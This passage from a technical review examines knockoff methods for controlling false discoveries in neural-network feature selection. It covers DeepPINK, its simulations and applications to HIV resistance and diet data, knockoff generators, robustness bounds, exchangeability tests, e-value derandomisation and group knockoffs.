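The scores can still be valid. Gimenez, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Knockoffs for the Mass*, show that the flip-sign property needs to hold only in distribution, meaning on average over the random choices in training as well as the data. An ordinary network meets this condition if it draws the starting weights of all 2p columns independently from the same distribution. Exchanging two columns then has the same effect as exchanging their starting weights, and both arrangements are equally likely. The starting weights are therefore as likely to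 favor a null feature as its knockoff, so the feature's score is still equally likely to be positive or negative.

The ordinary network already had the FDR guarantee, and the paired layer mainly increases power. It also strengthens the guarantee slightly, because with valid knockoffs DeepPINK limits the FDR for each fixed seed, while the ordinary network limits it on average over seeds.

Gimenez and colleagues add that even a network with poor predictions gives valid scores, although it may select few features. Good error control in an experiment is therefore weak evidence of a score's quality.

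### A decisive input with a score of zero

Suppose Y is exactly |X_1|, the absolute value of the first feature. A ReLU network can compute this perfectly as

|x| = relu(x) + relu(−x),

where relu(u) is u when u is positive and 0 otherwise. For x = 3 the two terms are 3 and 0, and for x = −3 they are 0 and 3.

To build this inside DeepPINK, set z_1 = 1 and z̃_1 = 0, so that the filter passes on the feature and ignores the knockoff. Two units in the first hidden layer receive the filter's output with weights 1 and −1. One unit in the second layer adds them up with weights 1 and 1, and the output copies that unit. All other weights are zero. The network predicts Y without error, and X_1 is the only feature that it uses. But the two paths from the filter to the output have products of 1 and −1, so

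w_1 = 1 + (−1) = 0 and W_1 = 0²·(1² − 0²) = 0.

Neither filter can select X_1, because both use cutoffs above zero. The filter weights identify the feature as clearly as possible, but multiplying by w_1 discards that information.

The path products would rarely cancel exactly in a trained network. If they were 1.1 and −1, w_1 would be 0.1 and the score of X_1 would be 0.01. A feature that enters as x, which ReLUs can compute as relu(x) − relu(−x), has path products of 1 and 1 and a score of 4. The score of X_1 would still have the right sign, but it would be 400 times smaller than that of a feature with a similar effect on the output, and it could easily rank below the scores of null features.

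The problem doesn't depend on this construction. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, each path contributes to the output's slope at either large positive or large negative inputs, depending on the sign of its first weight. The sum of the path products therefore equals the sum of the two slopes. For any function that is symmetric around zero, these slopes are opposite, so their sum is zero however the network computes the function. With a second hidden layer, the sum of the path products can be nonzero because the layer's units can switch off some of the paths, but the products can still cancel.

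Path products can also cancel when inputs interact. The function |x_1 + x_2| − |x_1 − x_2| is positive when the two inputs have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. If a network computes it from four ReLUs, the path products sum to zero for both inputs, so DeepPINK gives both a score of zero.

The cancellation affects only power, so the limit on false discoveries still holds. But it weakens Lu and colleagues' claim that practitioners no longer have to handcraft importance measures because deep networks can approximate any function. The network may well be able to represent the function, but the sum over paths is itself a handcrafted measure, and it suits some functions better than others.

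Some other scores avoid this cancellation. Zou and Tian argue that the magnitudes of weights deep inside a nonlinear network may not reflect relevance, so they use the length of the vector of first-layer weights attached to each column. In the example above, weights of 1 and −1 give a length of √2 instead of cancelling. Gimenez and colleagues replace one column at a time with its partner (a feature with its knockoff, or a knockoff with its feature) and record how much accuracy the network loses. In the example, replacing X_1 would ruin the predictions, while replacing its knockoff would not change them. However, averaging the network's gradients over the data can produce the same cancellation as summing over paths.

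### The 2018 simulations

Lu and colleagues tested DeepPINK on simulated data with 1,000 observations and eleven values of p between 50 and 3,000. They used the knockoff+ cutoff with a target FDR of 20% and repeated each setting 20 times. In the linear model, 30 randomly placed features had coefficients of 1.5 or −1.5. In the single-index model, the response was g(s) plus noise, where g(s) = s³/2 and s was a weighted sum of ten features with coefficients of the same size. The features were jointly normal, and the knockoffs were approximate because they relied on an estimate of the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix. The following table compares DeepPINK with the ordinary network at five of the eleven sizes.

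| Features (p) | Model | DeepPINK FDR | DeepPINK power | Ordinary FDR | Ordinary power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | linear | 0.046 | 1 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 200 | linear | 0.042 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 400 | linear | 0.022 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | linear | 0.023 | 0.97 | 0.007 | 0.40 |
| 3,000 | linear | 0.046 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 50 | cubic | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| 200 | cubic | 0.042 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
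| 400 | cubic | 0.022 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | cubic | 0.065 | 1 | 0.037 | 0.16 |
| 3,000 | cubic | 0.051 | 1 | 0.046 | 0.31 |

The difference in power is far too large and consistent to be noise, especially in the cubic model. DeepPINK also did better than the other methods that Lu and colleagues combined with knockoffs. A random forest never found more than 18% of the relevant features in the cubic model. A linear support vector regression found all of them in the linear model with up to 600 features, but almost none with 1,500 or more. DeepLIFT, which attributes a network's output to its inputs by comparing activations with those for a reference input, found between 7% and 90% of the relevant features in the cubic model.

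Lu and colleagues state that the ordinary network, DeepLIFT and the random forest control the FDR at the target level of 0.2. But their table shows an FDR of 0.29 for the ordinary network with 400 features in the linear model, and 0.32 for DeepLIFT with 2,500 features in the cubic model. They attributed the support vector regression's slight excess over 0.2 to the small number of repetitions, which may also explain these results. If the false discovery proportion varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 20 repetitions would have a standard error of about 0.045. An FDR of 0.29 would then be two standard errors above the target, which is not surprising among so many settings. The approximate knockoffs could also be responsible, and 20 repetitions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

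DeepPINK's error rates, by contrast, are puzzlingly low. Suppose that all 30 relevant features pass the cutoff and that the null scores are nonzero, with random signs that are equally likely to be positive or negative. The knockoff+ filter takes the lowest cutoff that satisfies its inequality, so (1 + N)/S ends up within 1/S of the target of 0.2. With many null features, the FDR must then lie between about 0.17 and 0.2. But with 1,500 features in the linear model, DeepPINK had a power of 1 and an FDR of only 0.007. Perhaps the L1 penalty pushed most null scores to exactly zero, so they were never counted. Or the approximate knockoffs may have tended to receive higher importance than the null features they copied. Neither would push the FDR above the target here. However, the second would mean that the knockoffs were not properly exchangeable with the features, and on other data the imbalance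 could favour the null features instead.

The simulations also favoured DeepPINK in two ways. First, both g(s) = s and g(s) = s³/2 always rise with s, so each feature's effect has the same direction everywhere and the path products are unlikely to cancel. A response that depended on |s| would have been a much harder test. Second, the features were only mildly correlated. Lu and colleagues set entry (j, k) of the precision matrix to 0.5^|j−k|, which gives each feature a correlation of about −0.4 with its immediate neighbours and none with any other feature.

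### Stronger correlation

Zou and Tian tested DeepPINK under much harder conditions. They simulated 20,000 observations of 500 features, and every fifth feature was relevant. Correlation between neighbours ranged from 0 to 0.8, so the two null features beside each relevant one could resemble it. The response was the sine of a weighted sum, and the noise had five times the variance of the signal.

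At a correlation of 0.8, DeepPINK selected almost no features. It stayed within its target FDR only because an empty selection counts as error-free. Zou and Tian found that averaging the scores over several random seeds gave little improvement for most of the methods they compared. They argue that this is because the data are ambiguous. When several correlated features explain the response about equally well, a fixed penalty forces an arbitrary choice between them, and changing the starting weights doesn't remove the ambiguity.

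They also used real smartphone sensor readings as features and simulated only the response. These readings are strongly correlated and far from normal, so the knockoffs could only be approximate. In this test DeepPINK frequently exceeded its target FDR, while their own method, GRIP2, stayed within it. Both methods have the flip-sign property, so that property can't explain the difference. With approximate knockoffs, neither method's FDR guarantee holds, and the choice of score affects the error rate as well as the power.

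Zou and Tian had an interest in showing the weaknesses of older methods, while Lu and colleagues had an interest in showing DeepPINK's strengths in 2018. DeepPINK also did poorly in a small comparison in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* by Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), who likewise proposed a competing method. The near-perfect power reported in 2018 therefore seems to be specific to conditions like those of the original simulations.

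### Mutations and drug resistance

Lu and colleagues then looked for mutations that make HIV-1 resistant to drugs. They reported results for 13 drugs, of which seven block the virus's protease and six block its reverse transcriptase. The response was the logarithm of the measured resistance, and each feature recorded whether a mutation was present. After they dropped mutations that appeared fewer than three times, each drug had 328 to 842 samples and 147 to 283 features.

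Nobody knows which mutations are null, so they compared the selections with an existing list of mutations associated with treatment by each class of drug. A selected mutation missing from the list counted as a false discovery. They ran DeepPINK, the original knockoff filter for linear models and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, all with a target false discovery rate of 20%. The conference poster by Lu and colleagues gives the counts for each drug, which add up as follows.

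| Method | On the list | Not on the list | Share not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPINK | 203 | 54 | 21% |
| Original knockoff filter | 169 | 49 | 22% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 190 | 97 | 34% |

The totals count a mutation once for each drug for which a method selected it. DeepPINK's best result was for the protease inhibitor amprenavir, where all 18 selections were on the list. The original filter selected nothing for three of the reverse transcriptase drugs, which accounts for most of its shortfall. For the seven protease inhibitors, it selected nearly as many listed mutations as DeepPINK (137 versus 142).

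For DeepPINK, the share of unlisted mutations averages just under 20% over the 13 drugs. This is consistent with the target but doesn't confirm it, because the list is an imperfect substitute for the truth. The list records which mutations are associated with treatment, but an associated mutation can still be null, and an unlisted one may be a real discovery. It also covers a whole class of drugs, so it can't show whether a mutation matters for one particular drug. It does show that the selections are related to resistance, and it allows a fair comparison between methods.

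The study is also a weak test of DeepPINK's design. Lu and colleagues built their knockoffs for normally distributed features, but a mutation is either present or absent. A normally distributed copy of a column of zeros and ones is easy to tell apart from the original, so swap exchangeability fails. A reviewer had criticized the restriction to normal features and asked whether Lu and colleagues had tried the ordinary network on these data. The paper reports no such comparison, so the evidence for the paired layer comes from the simulations.

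Zou and Tian repeated the analysis for the seven protease inhibitors with a stricter target of 5% and a different type of knockoff. DeepPINK selected no mutations in any of 50 trials, while GRIP2 found 22% of the listed mutations and a linear method found 19%. The stricter target may explain part of the change, because at 5% knockoff+ selects either nothing or at least 20 features, and DeepPINK selected between 17 and 38 for these drugs at 20%. But the linear method still found mutations at the same target. Zou and Tian also used the older fixed-design knockoffs, whose guarantee doesn't cover scores from neural networks, so the error rates they report for GRIP2 and DeepPINK are only empirical.

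### Diet, gut bacteria and body weight

The second application was much smaller, with data from 98 healthy volunteers. The 301 features were 214 measures of nutrient intake and the abundance of 87 groups (genera) of gut bacteria, and the response was body-mass index. With a target of 20%, DeepPINK selected eight nutrients and eight genera.

Lu and colleagues cite earlier publications in support of all sixteen. Three of the genera are also among the four that an earlier analysis selected with a Lasso. But that analysis used data from the same cross-sectional study, so the agreement shows only that two methods found similar patterns in the same people.

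Some of the other citations are only loosely related to the finding. The one for dietary choline is a trial in which patients received injections of phosphatidylcholine and another compound into the fat under their skin. The paper cited for one genus is about mice on a high-fat diet, and the paper for another is about diabetes in pregnancy. Such papers can make a selection plausible, but they can't show that the feature is non-null.

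The list of nutrients gives reason for doubt. Two of the eight are phenylalanine from aspartame and aspartic acid from aspartame. Aspartame contains these two amino acids in a fixed ratio, so if the nutrient database calculated both from aspartame intake, each column determines the other. As with the duplicated height columns, both features would then be null, and exact knockoffs would have given both a score of zero. DeepPINK selected both, which suggests that the knockoffs were inexact, as is likely with 301 features and only 98 people. Two more of the eight are choline intake with and without supplements, which must be nearly the same for anyone who takes few supplements.

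There are so many nutrients and so much research on obesity that a determined search would probably find a supporting paper for many of the features DeepPINK left out. To make the agreement more convincing, Lu and colleagues could have run the same search on sixteen unselected features, ideally using a searcher who didn't know which features DeepPINK had selected.

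## How knockoffs are generated, checked and averaged

When the features are normally distributed and the analyst knows their covariances, an exact formula produces valid knockoffs. In other cases, including both real applications of DeepPINK, the knockoffs are approximate, so the error rate can exceed the target.

### The formula for normal features

Suppose the features are jointly normal with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Given one observation x, Candès and colleagues draw its knockoffs from a normal distribution with

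mean x − diag(s)·Σ⁻¹·x

covariance 2·diag(s) − diag(s)·Σ⁻¹·diag(s).

The vector s holds one nonnegative number per feature, and diag(s) is the matrix with these numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The analyst chooses s, and only the covariance between a feature and its own knockoff depends on it. X_j has the same covariance with the knockoff of another feature X_k as with X_k itself, as swap exchangeability requires. For standardised features, which have a variance of 1, the correlation between X_j and X̃_j is 1 − s_j.

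Setting s to zero makes every knockoff an exact copy of its feature. Larger values make the knockoffs differ more from their features, but no distribution has the required covariances if 2Σ − diag(s) has a negative eigenvalue. For two standardised features with a correlation r between 0 and 1, the smaller eigenvalue of 2Σ is 2(1 − r), so a value of s shared by both features can be at most 2(1 − r). Values above 1 would make each feature's correlation with its knockoff negative, so the usual choice is s = min(1, 2(1 − r)).

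| Correlation r between the features | s | Correlation of each feature with its knockoff | Variance of X_1 − X̃_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

A score can separate X_1 from its knockoff only where the two columns differ. The variance of their difference at r = 0.95 is a tenth of its value at r = 0.5, so power falls. A better generator can't do much about this, because exchangeability itself limits how much the columns can differ.

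*Semi-knockoffs* (2026) points out that exchangeability constrains all the features and knockoffs jointly, so it is not enough to draw each knockoff separately from the distribution of its feature given the other features, though that would be simpler. With r = 0.5, separate draws would give X̃_1 and X̃_2 a correlation of only 0.125, when it should be 0.5.

### When the knockoffs can replace the features

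At r = 0.5 the formula seems to give ideal knockoffs, since each is uncorrelated with its feature. Written out, they are

X̃_1 = −X_1/3 + 2X_2/3 + e

X̃_2 = 2X_1/3 − X_2/3 + e,

where e is random noise with a variance of 2/3. The noise is the same in both lines, so subtracting one from the other gives X_1 + X̃_1 = X_2 + X̃_2. Anyone who knows three of the four columns can therefore calculate the fourth.

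This can destroy the method's power. Suppose Y is X_1 − X_2 plus noise. Since X_1 − X_2 equals X̃_2 − X̃_1, a model that uses only the knockoffs predicts Y as well as one that uses only the features. Both features are strongly relevant, but no score can rank them above their knockoffs without prior knowledge of the signs of their effects, however much data there is.

Spector and Janson (2020), in *Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability*, showed that this is a general problem with the standard advice to make the correlations between features and their knockoffs as small as possible. They considered normal features with the same correlation, at least 0.5, between every pair, and a response that depends on a weighted sum of the features. If the weights come from a uniform distribution centred on zero, many groups of features have weights that nearly cancel, as in the example. The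 average power then tends to zero as the number of features, p, and the number of observations grow, provided the latter grows more slowly than p^(2−ε) for some positive ε. The result covers every score that treats the features alike regardless of their position, including the usual scores from neural networks.

In this situation, the knockoffs still show that either the feature or its copy matters, but not which one. Relevant features therefore tend to get scores that are large in magnitude but random in sign. When a relevant feature gets a large negative score, the filter doesn't select it and also raises the cutoff for all the others, because it counts the score as evidence of false discoveries. Spector and Janson illustrate this with 190 observations of 100 features. Half of the features are relevant, and the pairwise correlations are 0.6.

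Their alternative makes each feature hard to predict from everything else. It chooses the knockoffs that minimise

Σ_j 1 / Var(X_j given the other features and all the knockoffs),

where Var is the average variance that remains. The reciprocal makes the sum very large if even one feature is almost predictable. A second version maximises the joint entropy of the features and knockoffs, which has a similar effect.

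For the two features with r = 0.5, minimising the sum gives s of about 0.58. The correlation between each feature and its knockoff rises from 0 to 0.42, but the share of X_1's variance that the other three columns cannot predict also rises, from 0% to 64%. That share cannot exceed 75%, because X_2 alone predicts a quarter of the variance. At r = 0.95, X_2 leaves less than 10% of X_1's variance unexplained, and minimising the sum can preserve only about 7%. This method prevents an avoidable loss of power, but near-copies remain hard to tell apart.

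Spector and Janson found that their new knockoffs often had far higher power than the standard ones in simulations with correlated features, even when the response was strongly nonlinear. They found no setting in which the standard knockoffs were more than slightly better, so the new ones are a sensible default.

### Training a generator

Most data are not normal, and the analyst seldom knows their distribution. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2018), in *Deep Knockoffs*, train a neural network to produce the knockoffs. It takes one observation and some random noise as input and returns a knockoff for each feature. Ordinary generative models learn from examples of the desired output, but nobody has examples of correct knockoffs. The training objective therefore has to measure exchangeability directly:

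1. Split a batch of observations into two halves and generate knockoffs for both.
2. In the second half, swap features with their knockoffs. Do this once for all features and once for a random subset that includes each feature with probability 1/2.
3. Measure how much the distribution of the swapped half differs from that of the unswapped half.
4. Adjust the generator's weights to reduce the difference, and repeat with a new split and a new subset.

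Step 3 uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which relies on a kernel, a function that gives a high value to pairs of similar observations. The discrepancy is the average similarity within the first half, plus that within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the halves. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, not just equal in their means and covariances. Romano and colleagues prove that the expected value of this objective is zero exactly when the knockoffs are valid.

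A generator that returns its input unchanged also reaches zero, because exact copies are valid knockoffs, but they make every comparison a tie. Romano and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pushes the correlation between each feature and its knockoff toward 1 − s_j, with s chosen to make these correlations as small as possible. Spector and Janson later criticised this target because it can reduce power, so the trained knockoffs may have the same problem. The penalty can also conflict with exchangeability, in which case training produces a compromise between the two.

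Other generators measure exchangeability differently. KnockoffGAN, by Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar (2019), trains the generator against a second network trained to detect swapped features. Romano and colleagues note that it requires training four interacting networks at once, and that such adversarial training is difficult. DDLK, by Sudarshan, Tansey and Ranganath (2020), first fits a probability model to the features. It then minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, under the swap that makes it largest. DeepDRK, by Shen and colleagues (2024), also trains against adversarial swaps and penalises dependence between features and knockoffs. After training, it mixes shuffled rows of the original data into the knockoffs, which further reduces the dependence but somewhat weakens exchangeability.

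None of these objectives guarantees exchangeability, unlike exact constructions such as the formula for normal features with the correct Σ. Valid knockoffs would minimise the swap-based objectives if there were unlimited data and no penalty for dependence, but real training has finite data and may stop at a poor solution. Romano and colleagues prove only that the gradient becomes small on average during optimisation. Matching means and covariances alone gives even less assurance, because invalid knockoffs can match them perfectly.

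Romano and colleagues compared their generator with this weaker approach, which treats the features as normally distributed. They trained on 10,000 observations of 100 features, then simulated responses with 30 relevant features and a target FDR of 10%. The simpler method did just as well for normal features, a mixture of normal distributions and simulated genotypes. In two other cases, only the trained generator controlled the FDR.

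The first case was a heavy-tailed t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. In such data, some observations are extreme in many features at once, but the formula for normal features adds noise of the same size to every observation. In the second case, 30 randomly chosen features in each observation shared a single value, and the other 70 were zero. Any two features had a correlation of only 0.29, but their dependence was extremely strong. Weak correlations therefore don't guarantee that normal knockoffs will work.

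### DiffKnock and fresh draws from noise

Diffusion models generate data by removing noise step by step. In *DiffKnock*, Ge and Lu (2025) train one on the features by adding noise to real observations and having a transformer predict that noise. To make knockoffs, they start from pure noise and apply the transformer 1,000 times. They then replace each generated column's values with the real feature's values of the same rank, so both columns contain the same set of numbers.

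The basic flaw in this procedure is that the generator starts from noise unrelated to the observation, so the knockoffs are essentially fresh draws, independent of the features they should imitate. Romano and colleagues had already noted that such draws fail for the same reason as shuffled columns. The training objective also involves no swaps.

Ge and Lu prove that each knockoff column has the right distribution on its own, and they give a bound on the FDR when exchangeability is only approximate. But they measure the approximation error by swapping all the features at once. An independent copy of the features has zero error by this measure, yet can still provide very poor controls. Suppose 100 standardised features have pairwise correlations of 0.5, Y is X_1 plus noise, and the importance score is the absolute covariance with Y. With enough data, each of the 99 null features scores about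 0.5 and its independent copy about 0. The filter then selects all 100 features, and 99% of the selections are false. The bound would put the FDR close to the target, so it can't be correct as stated.

In Ge and Lu's simulations, the FDR nevertheless mostly stayed below the 20% target. Each data set had 1,000 observations of 50 genes, five of which affected the response, and correlations within blocks of genes ranged from 0.4 to 0.8. They ran 50 simulations at each of 20 effect strengths from 0.5 to 7. They mention eight types of response but describe six. They used the same knockoffs with two scores from a network with DeepPINK's paired layer. One is DeepPINK's own score, which sums the products of weights along paths, and the other averages the absolute gradient of the loss.

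| Response | Power with gradient score | Power with DeepPINK's score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | near 1 above strength 2 | near 1 above strength 2 |
| Several frequencies | near 1 above strength 2 | near 1 above strength 2 |
| Polynomial | lower than with DeepPINK's score | near 0.8 for strong effects |
| Mixed | near 1 above strength 3 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Compressed, then expanded | 0.9 at strength 7 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
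| Passed through several layers | near 1 | below 0.4 |

With the last type of response, the FDR for DeepPINK's score rose as high as 0.3 at some strengths. Elsewhere the flaw may have done little harm because the problem was easy. With 20 observations per gene and strong effects, the network can rely on the five relevant genes directly, so their correlated neighbours add little to its predictions. Five is also the smallest number of genes that knockoff+ can select at this target. The simulations are therefore a better test of the scores than of the knockoffs. Ge and Lu conclude that gradients suit effects that vary across the input range. The results are also consistent with path products cancelling, since absolute gradients can't cancel each other.

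### How much error the guarantee tolerates

Approximate knockoffs don't have to ruin the guarantee. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, derived a bound that depends on how well the analyst knows the distribution of each feature given the others. Let P_j be the true conditional distribution of feature j and Q_j the estimate behind the knockoffs. For each feature they define

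KL_j = Σ_i log [ P_j(x_ij)·Q_j(x̃_ij) / (Q_j(x_ij)·P_j(x̃_ij)) ],

where i runs over the observations and every probability is conditional on the other features in that observation. A large value means that someone who knew the true distribution could tell the original column from its knockoff. If the estimate is exact, KL_j is zero. For any ε of zero or more, the knockoff+ filter then satisfies

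FDR ≤ q·e^ε + P(KL_j is above ε for at least one null feature).

If q = 0.1 and KL_j never exceeds ε for any null feature, the FDR is at most 0.111 for ε = 0.1, 0.165 for ε = 0.5 and 0.272 for ε = 1. If KL_j exceeds 0.5 for at least one null feature in 5% of repetitions, the bound for ε = 0.5 rises to 0.215.

Small errors add up because KL_j sums over all observations. Barber and colleagues consider estimates for which the logarithm in the formula is at most δ for any single observation. With 1,000 observations of 1,000 features and q = 0.1, their upper bound on the FDR is about 0.12 if δ is 0.001, but about 0.55 if δ is 0.01. A useful guarantee would therefore require estimated probability ratios that are accurate to within about 0.1%. Adding observations without improving the estimate weakens the bound, because the originals become easier to tell from their knockoffs.

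An analyst can rarely check the bound, because KL_j depends on the true distribution P_j, which she usually doesn't know. She also doesn't know which features are null, so she would have to check all of them. The theorem also assumes that the estimate doesn't depend on the data under analysis. For normal features with at most three nonzero entries in each column of the precision matrix, and again 1,000 observations of 1,000 features, the theory requires far more than 140,000 extra observations without responses.

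In practice the method is usually more robust than this. The bound covers every score with the flip-sign property, even one designed to exploit errors in the knockoffs, whereas realistic scores look for a relation to Y. Barber and colleagues also show that no bound that holds for all selection methods can be much better. *ARK* (2023) argues for a different measure of closeness, partly under stronger assumptions about the data. If the features follow a t-distribution and the analyst uses normal knockoffs, the KL bound approaches the target only if the square of the degrees of freedom is much larger than n·min(n, p). With 1,000 observations of 1,000 features, the degrees of freedom must far exceed 1,000, and a t-distribution with that many is almost indistinguishable from a normal one.

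### Testing the knockoffs

Analysts can at least test for exchangeability, because this needs no knowledge of P_j. Romano and colleagues compare the original data with a swapped version on observations that they didn't use for training. They apply four tests:

- The covariance test compares the two covariance matrices and misses all other differences.
- The discrepancy test uses the same measure as the training objective.
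- The nearest-neighbour test pools both data sets and finds the closest neighbour of each observation. If the distributions agree, the neighbour comes from the same data set about half the time, and a higher share shows a difference.
- The energy test compares distances between the two data sets with distances within each.

A test that swaps every feature with its knockoff at once can't detect knockoffs drawn independently of the features, as in DiffKnock, so the tests should also swap random subsets. Comparing each column with its own knockoff is an even weaker check. Ge and Lu report near-zero differences between individual columns and their knockoffs, but their rank matching guarantees this however poor the knockoffs are. Exact copies of the features pass every exchangeability test, so an analyst should also check how well the knockoffs predict the features.

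In *When Knockoffs fail* (2024), Blain and colleagues instead train a classifier to separate the two samples. If it does better than chance on new observations, the knockoffs are not exchangeable. They found that widely used generators violated exchangeability in common settings, especially when the features depended strongly on each other. They propose building each knockoff from a prediction of its feature based on all the others, which restored error control in their simulations.

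A failed test doesn't mean that the FDR is too high, because the score may be insensitive to the error. Candès and colleagues suggested checking the FDR more directly by keeping the real features, simulating responses from a known relation, and counting the false discoveries. This check uses the actual knockoffs, but it measures the FDR only for the relations that the analyst simulates.

Even perfect knockoffs give no guarantee unless the score treats them and the original features symmetrically. *Semi-knockoffs* warns that this symmetry is missing when an analyst takes a trained network, replaces one feature at a time with its knockoff, and records the loss of accuracy. The network learned only from the original features, so a null feature that it relies on by chance will look more important than its knockoff.

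### Different draws, different selections

Redrawing valid knockoffs can considerably change which features are selected, as it did in the Crohn's disease study. With a deep network, the training seed adds variation because different starting weights can lead to different scores on the same data.

Small changes in the scores can have large effects on the final list. In the earlier example with twelve scores, knockoff+ selected six features at q = 0.2. If the score of −4 had been −6.2, knockoff+ would have selected none.

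Ge and Lu analyzed real data from 570 mouse cells 100 times, each time splitting the cells at random and screening for promising genes before applying the filter. With 50 screened genes and DeepPINK's score, the most frequent gene appeared in 92% of the selections. With 500, the most frequent gene appeared in only 35%, and with the gradient score no gene appeared in more than 3%. The splits and screened genes changed along with the knockoffs, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the knockoffs.

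An obvious remedy is to average each feature's score W_j over several runs, which is safe if the runs use the same knockoffs and differ only in the training seed. If the knockoffs also change, the average can lose the symmetry of the null scores. Suppose the importance scores of null features and all knockoffs are independent and follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has many small values and a few large ones. After enough knockoff draws, the average W_j is the feature's own importance minus 1, so it can never be below −1 but is above 1 for about 14% of null features. With 1,000 null features and no relevant ones, there would be many large positive scores and no equally large negative ones, and the filter would select well over 100 features.

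Another common way to combine runs is to keep every feature selected in at least half of them, but the resulting list can consist entirely of false discoveries even when each run has a low FDP. A null feature that happens to be associated with Y in one data set keeps that association however often the analyst redraws the knockoffs, so it can be selected in every run. Suppose each run at q = 0.2 selects the same two null features and 13 of 60 weakly relevant ones, with a different 13 each time. If two features have large negative scores in each run, the estimated FDP is (1 + 2)/15 = 0.2, and the true FDP is 2/15, or 13%. Each relevant feature appears in about 22% of the runs, so the vote keeps only the two null features.

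### Combining runs with e-values

In *Derandomized knockoffs*, Ren and Barber (2022) combine runs while keeping the guarantee. They use e-values, nonnegative numbers that measure evidence against a null hypothesis. An ordinary e-value averages at most 1 when its null hypothesis is true. Knockoffs need only a weaker condition, that the e-values of the null features sum to at most p on average, where p is the total number of features. The procedure has four steps.

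1. Draw new knockoffs for each run, train the network and compute the scores.
2. Find the knockoff+ cutoff t in each run. Give every selected feature the e-value p/(1 + N(t)), where N(t) is again the number of scores at or below −t. Give all other features an e-value of 0.
3. Average each feature's e-values over the runs.
4. Sort the features by their averages and find the largest k for which the k-th average is at least p/(q·k). Select the top k features.

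The last step is the e-BH procedure, a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values. With a single run, the method selects the same features as knockoff+. If the filter selects S features, their e-values reach p/(q·S) exactly when (1 + N)/S is at most q, which is the knockoff+ condition.

The proof reuses the ratio from the original knockoff argument. In one run, the e-values of the null features add up to p·V⁺/(1 + N), where V⁺ is the number of null features selected. This sum is at most p on average, because V⁺/(1 + V⁻) is at most 1 on average. Averaging over runs preserves the limit, even though the runs share the same data and are far from independent. If the final list has k features, each of them has an average e-value of at least p/(q·k). Its share of the list, 1/k, is therefore at most q/p times its e-value. Adding up these shares for the selected null features gives

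FDP ≤ (q/p) · (sum of the average e-values of all null features),

and the right-hand side is at most q on average.

The runs can use a different target from the final step, because the limit on the sum holds for any target within a run. A stricter target within the runs is often better. Suppose there are 50 features, the final target is 0.2, and each of three runs uses a target of 0.1. The first two runs select ten features each, with no large negative scores, and the third selects none. Each selected feature gets an e-value of 50/(1 + 0) = 50 in that run. If eight features appear in both lists, their e-values average 100/3, or 33.3, across the three runs, while the four features that appear in only one list average 16.7. A list of eight requires an average of at least 50/(0.2·8) = 31.25, so the eight shared features are selected. Adding the other four would make a list of twelve, which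 requires at least 20.8, so they are left out.

This tolerance can disappear if the target is also 0.2 within the runs. A run that selects five features and has no large negative scores again gives each feature an e-value of 50. But a final list of five requires an average of 50, so each of the five would have to appear in every such run.

In the voting example, each of the two null features has an e-value of p/3 in every run. Selecting two features requires an average e-value of at least 2.5·p for each, and the relevant features' averages are too low to support a longer list, so the procedure selects nothing. The procedure still requires valid knockoffs, because errors in the generator affect every run in the same way and don't average out. It also multiplies the computation needed for training, since 50 runs need 50 networks.

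## Knockoff methods for groups, sequences and interactions

DeepPINK tests features one at a time. Some later methods use knockoffs to test groups of features, whole time series or interactions between pairs of features. Others test single features but score them differently. Changing what is tested also changes the null hypothesis and which swaps between features and their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution unchanged.

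### Groups of features

*Deep-gKnock* (Zhu and Zhao, 2019) selects groups of features that the analyst defines in advance, such as all the measured variants of one gene. A group is null if Y is independent of it given the other groups. The group-wise FDR is the expected share of selected groups that are null.

Grouping solves the problem of duplicated features. The two height columns are each null on their own, but they form a non-null group because no other feature records height.

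Grouping also makes it easier to construct useful knockoffs. Only whole groups trade places with their knockoffs, so X̃_1 no longer needs the same correlation as X_1 with the other features in its group. In the formula for normal features, the diagonal matrix diag(s) becomes a matrix with one block per group:

S_j = η·Σ_j,

where Σ_j is the covariance matrix of group j. The number η is at most 1 and has to be small when some groups are highly correlated with each other. If the groups are independent, η is 1 and each group's knockoffs are a fresh draw, unrelated to the originals. Two features with a correlation of 0.95 can then have knockoffs that differ from them completely. Tested separately, each would have a correlation of 0.9 with its knockoff.

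The network follows DeepPINK, but each filter receives a whole group and its knockoffs. Zhu and Zhao score the group by summing the squares of its filter weights and multiplying the sum by the path products from the later layers. They score its knockoffs the same way, and the statistic is the difference between the two squared scores.

Each filter passes on a single weighted sum, so the network can't represent, for example, the product x1·x2 if both features are in the same group. That would require at least two different weighted sums of them. This limitation affects power but not the error guarantee.

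Zhu and Zhao simulated 1,000 features in 100 groups of ten, with 20 relevant groups and a target group-wise false discovery rate (FDR) of 0.20. They varied the sample size and the correlations, and ran each setting 100 times. With a linear response, Deep-gKnock found at least 95% of the relevant groups, and its group-wise FDR was between 0.11 and 0.23. The FDR of Group-SLOPE, an earlier method for linear models, reached 0.40.

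The second response was (s/20)³ + 4(s/20)², where s is a weighted sum of the features. Power was lower, between 0.53 and 0.94. The squared term is symmetric around zero, so cancelling path products may partly explain the drop. The group-wise FDR reached 0.25 in one setting. If the false discovery proportion had a standard deviation of 0.15 between repetitions, 0.25 would be more than three standard errors above the target, so the claim of consistent FDR control is a little too strong.

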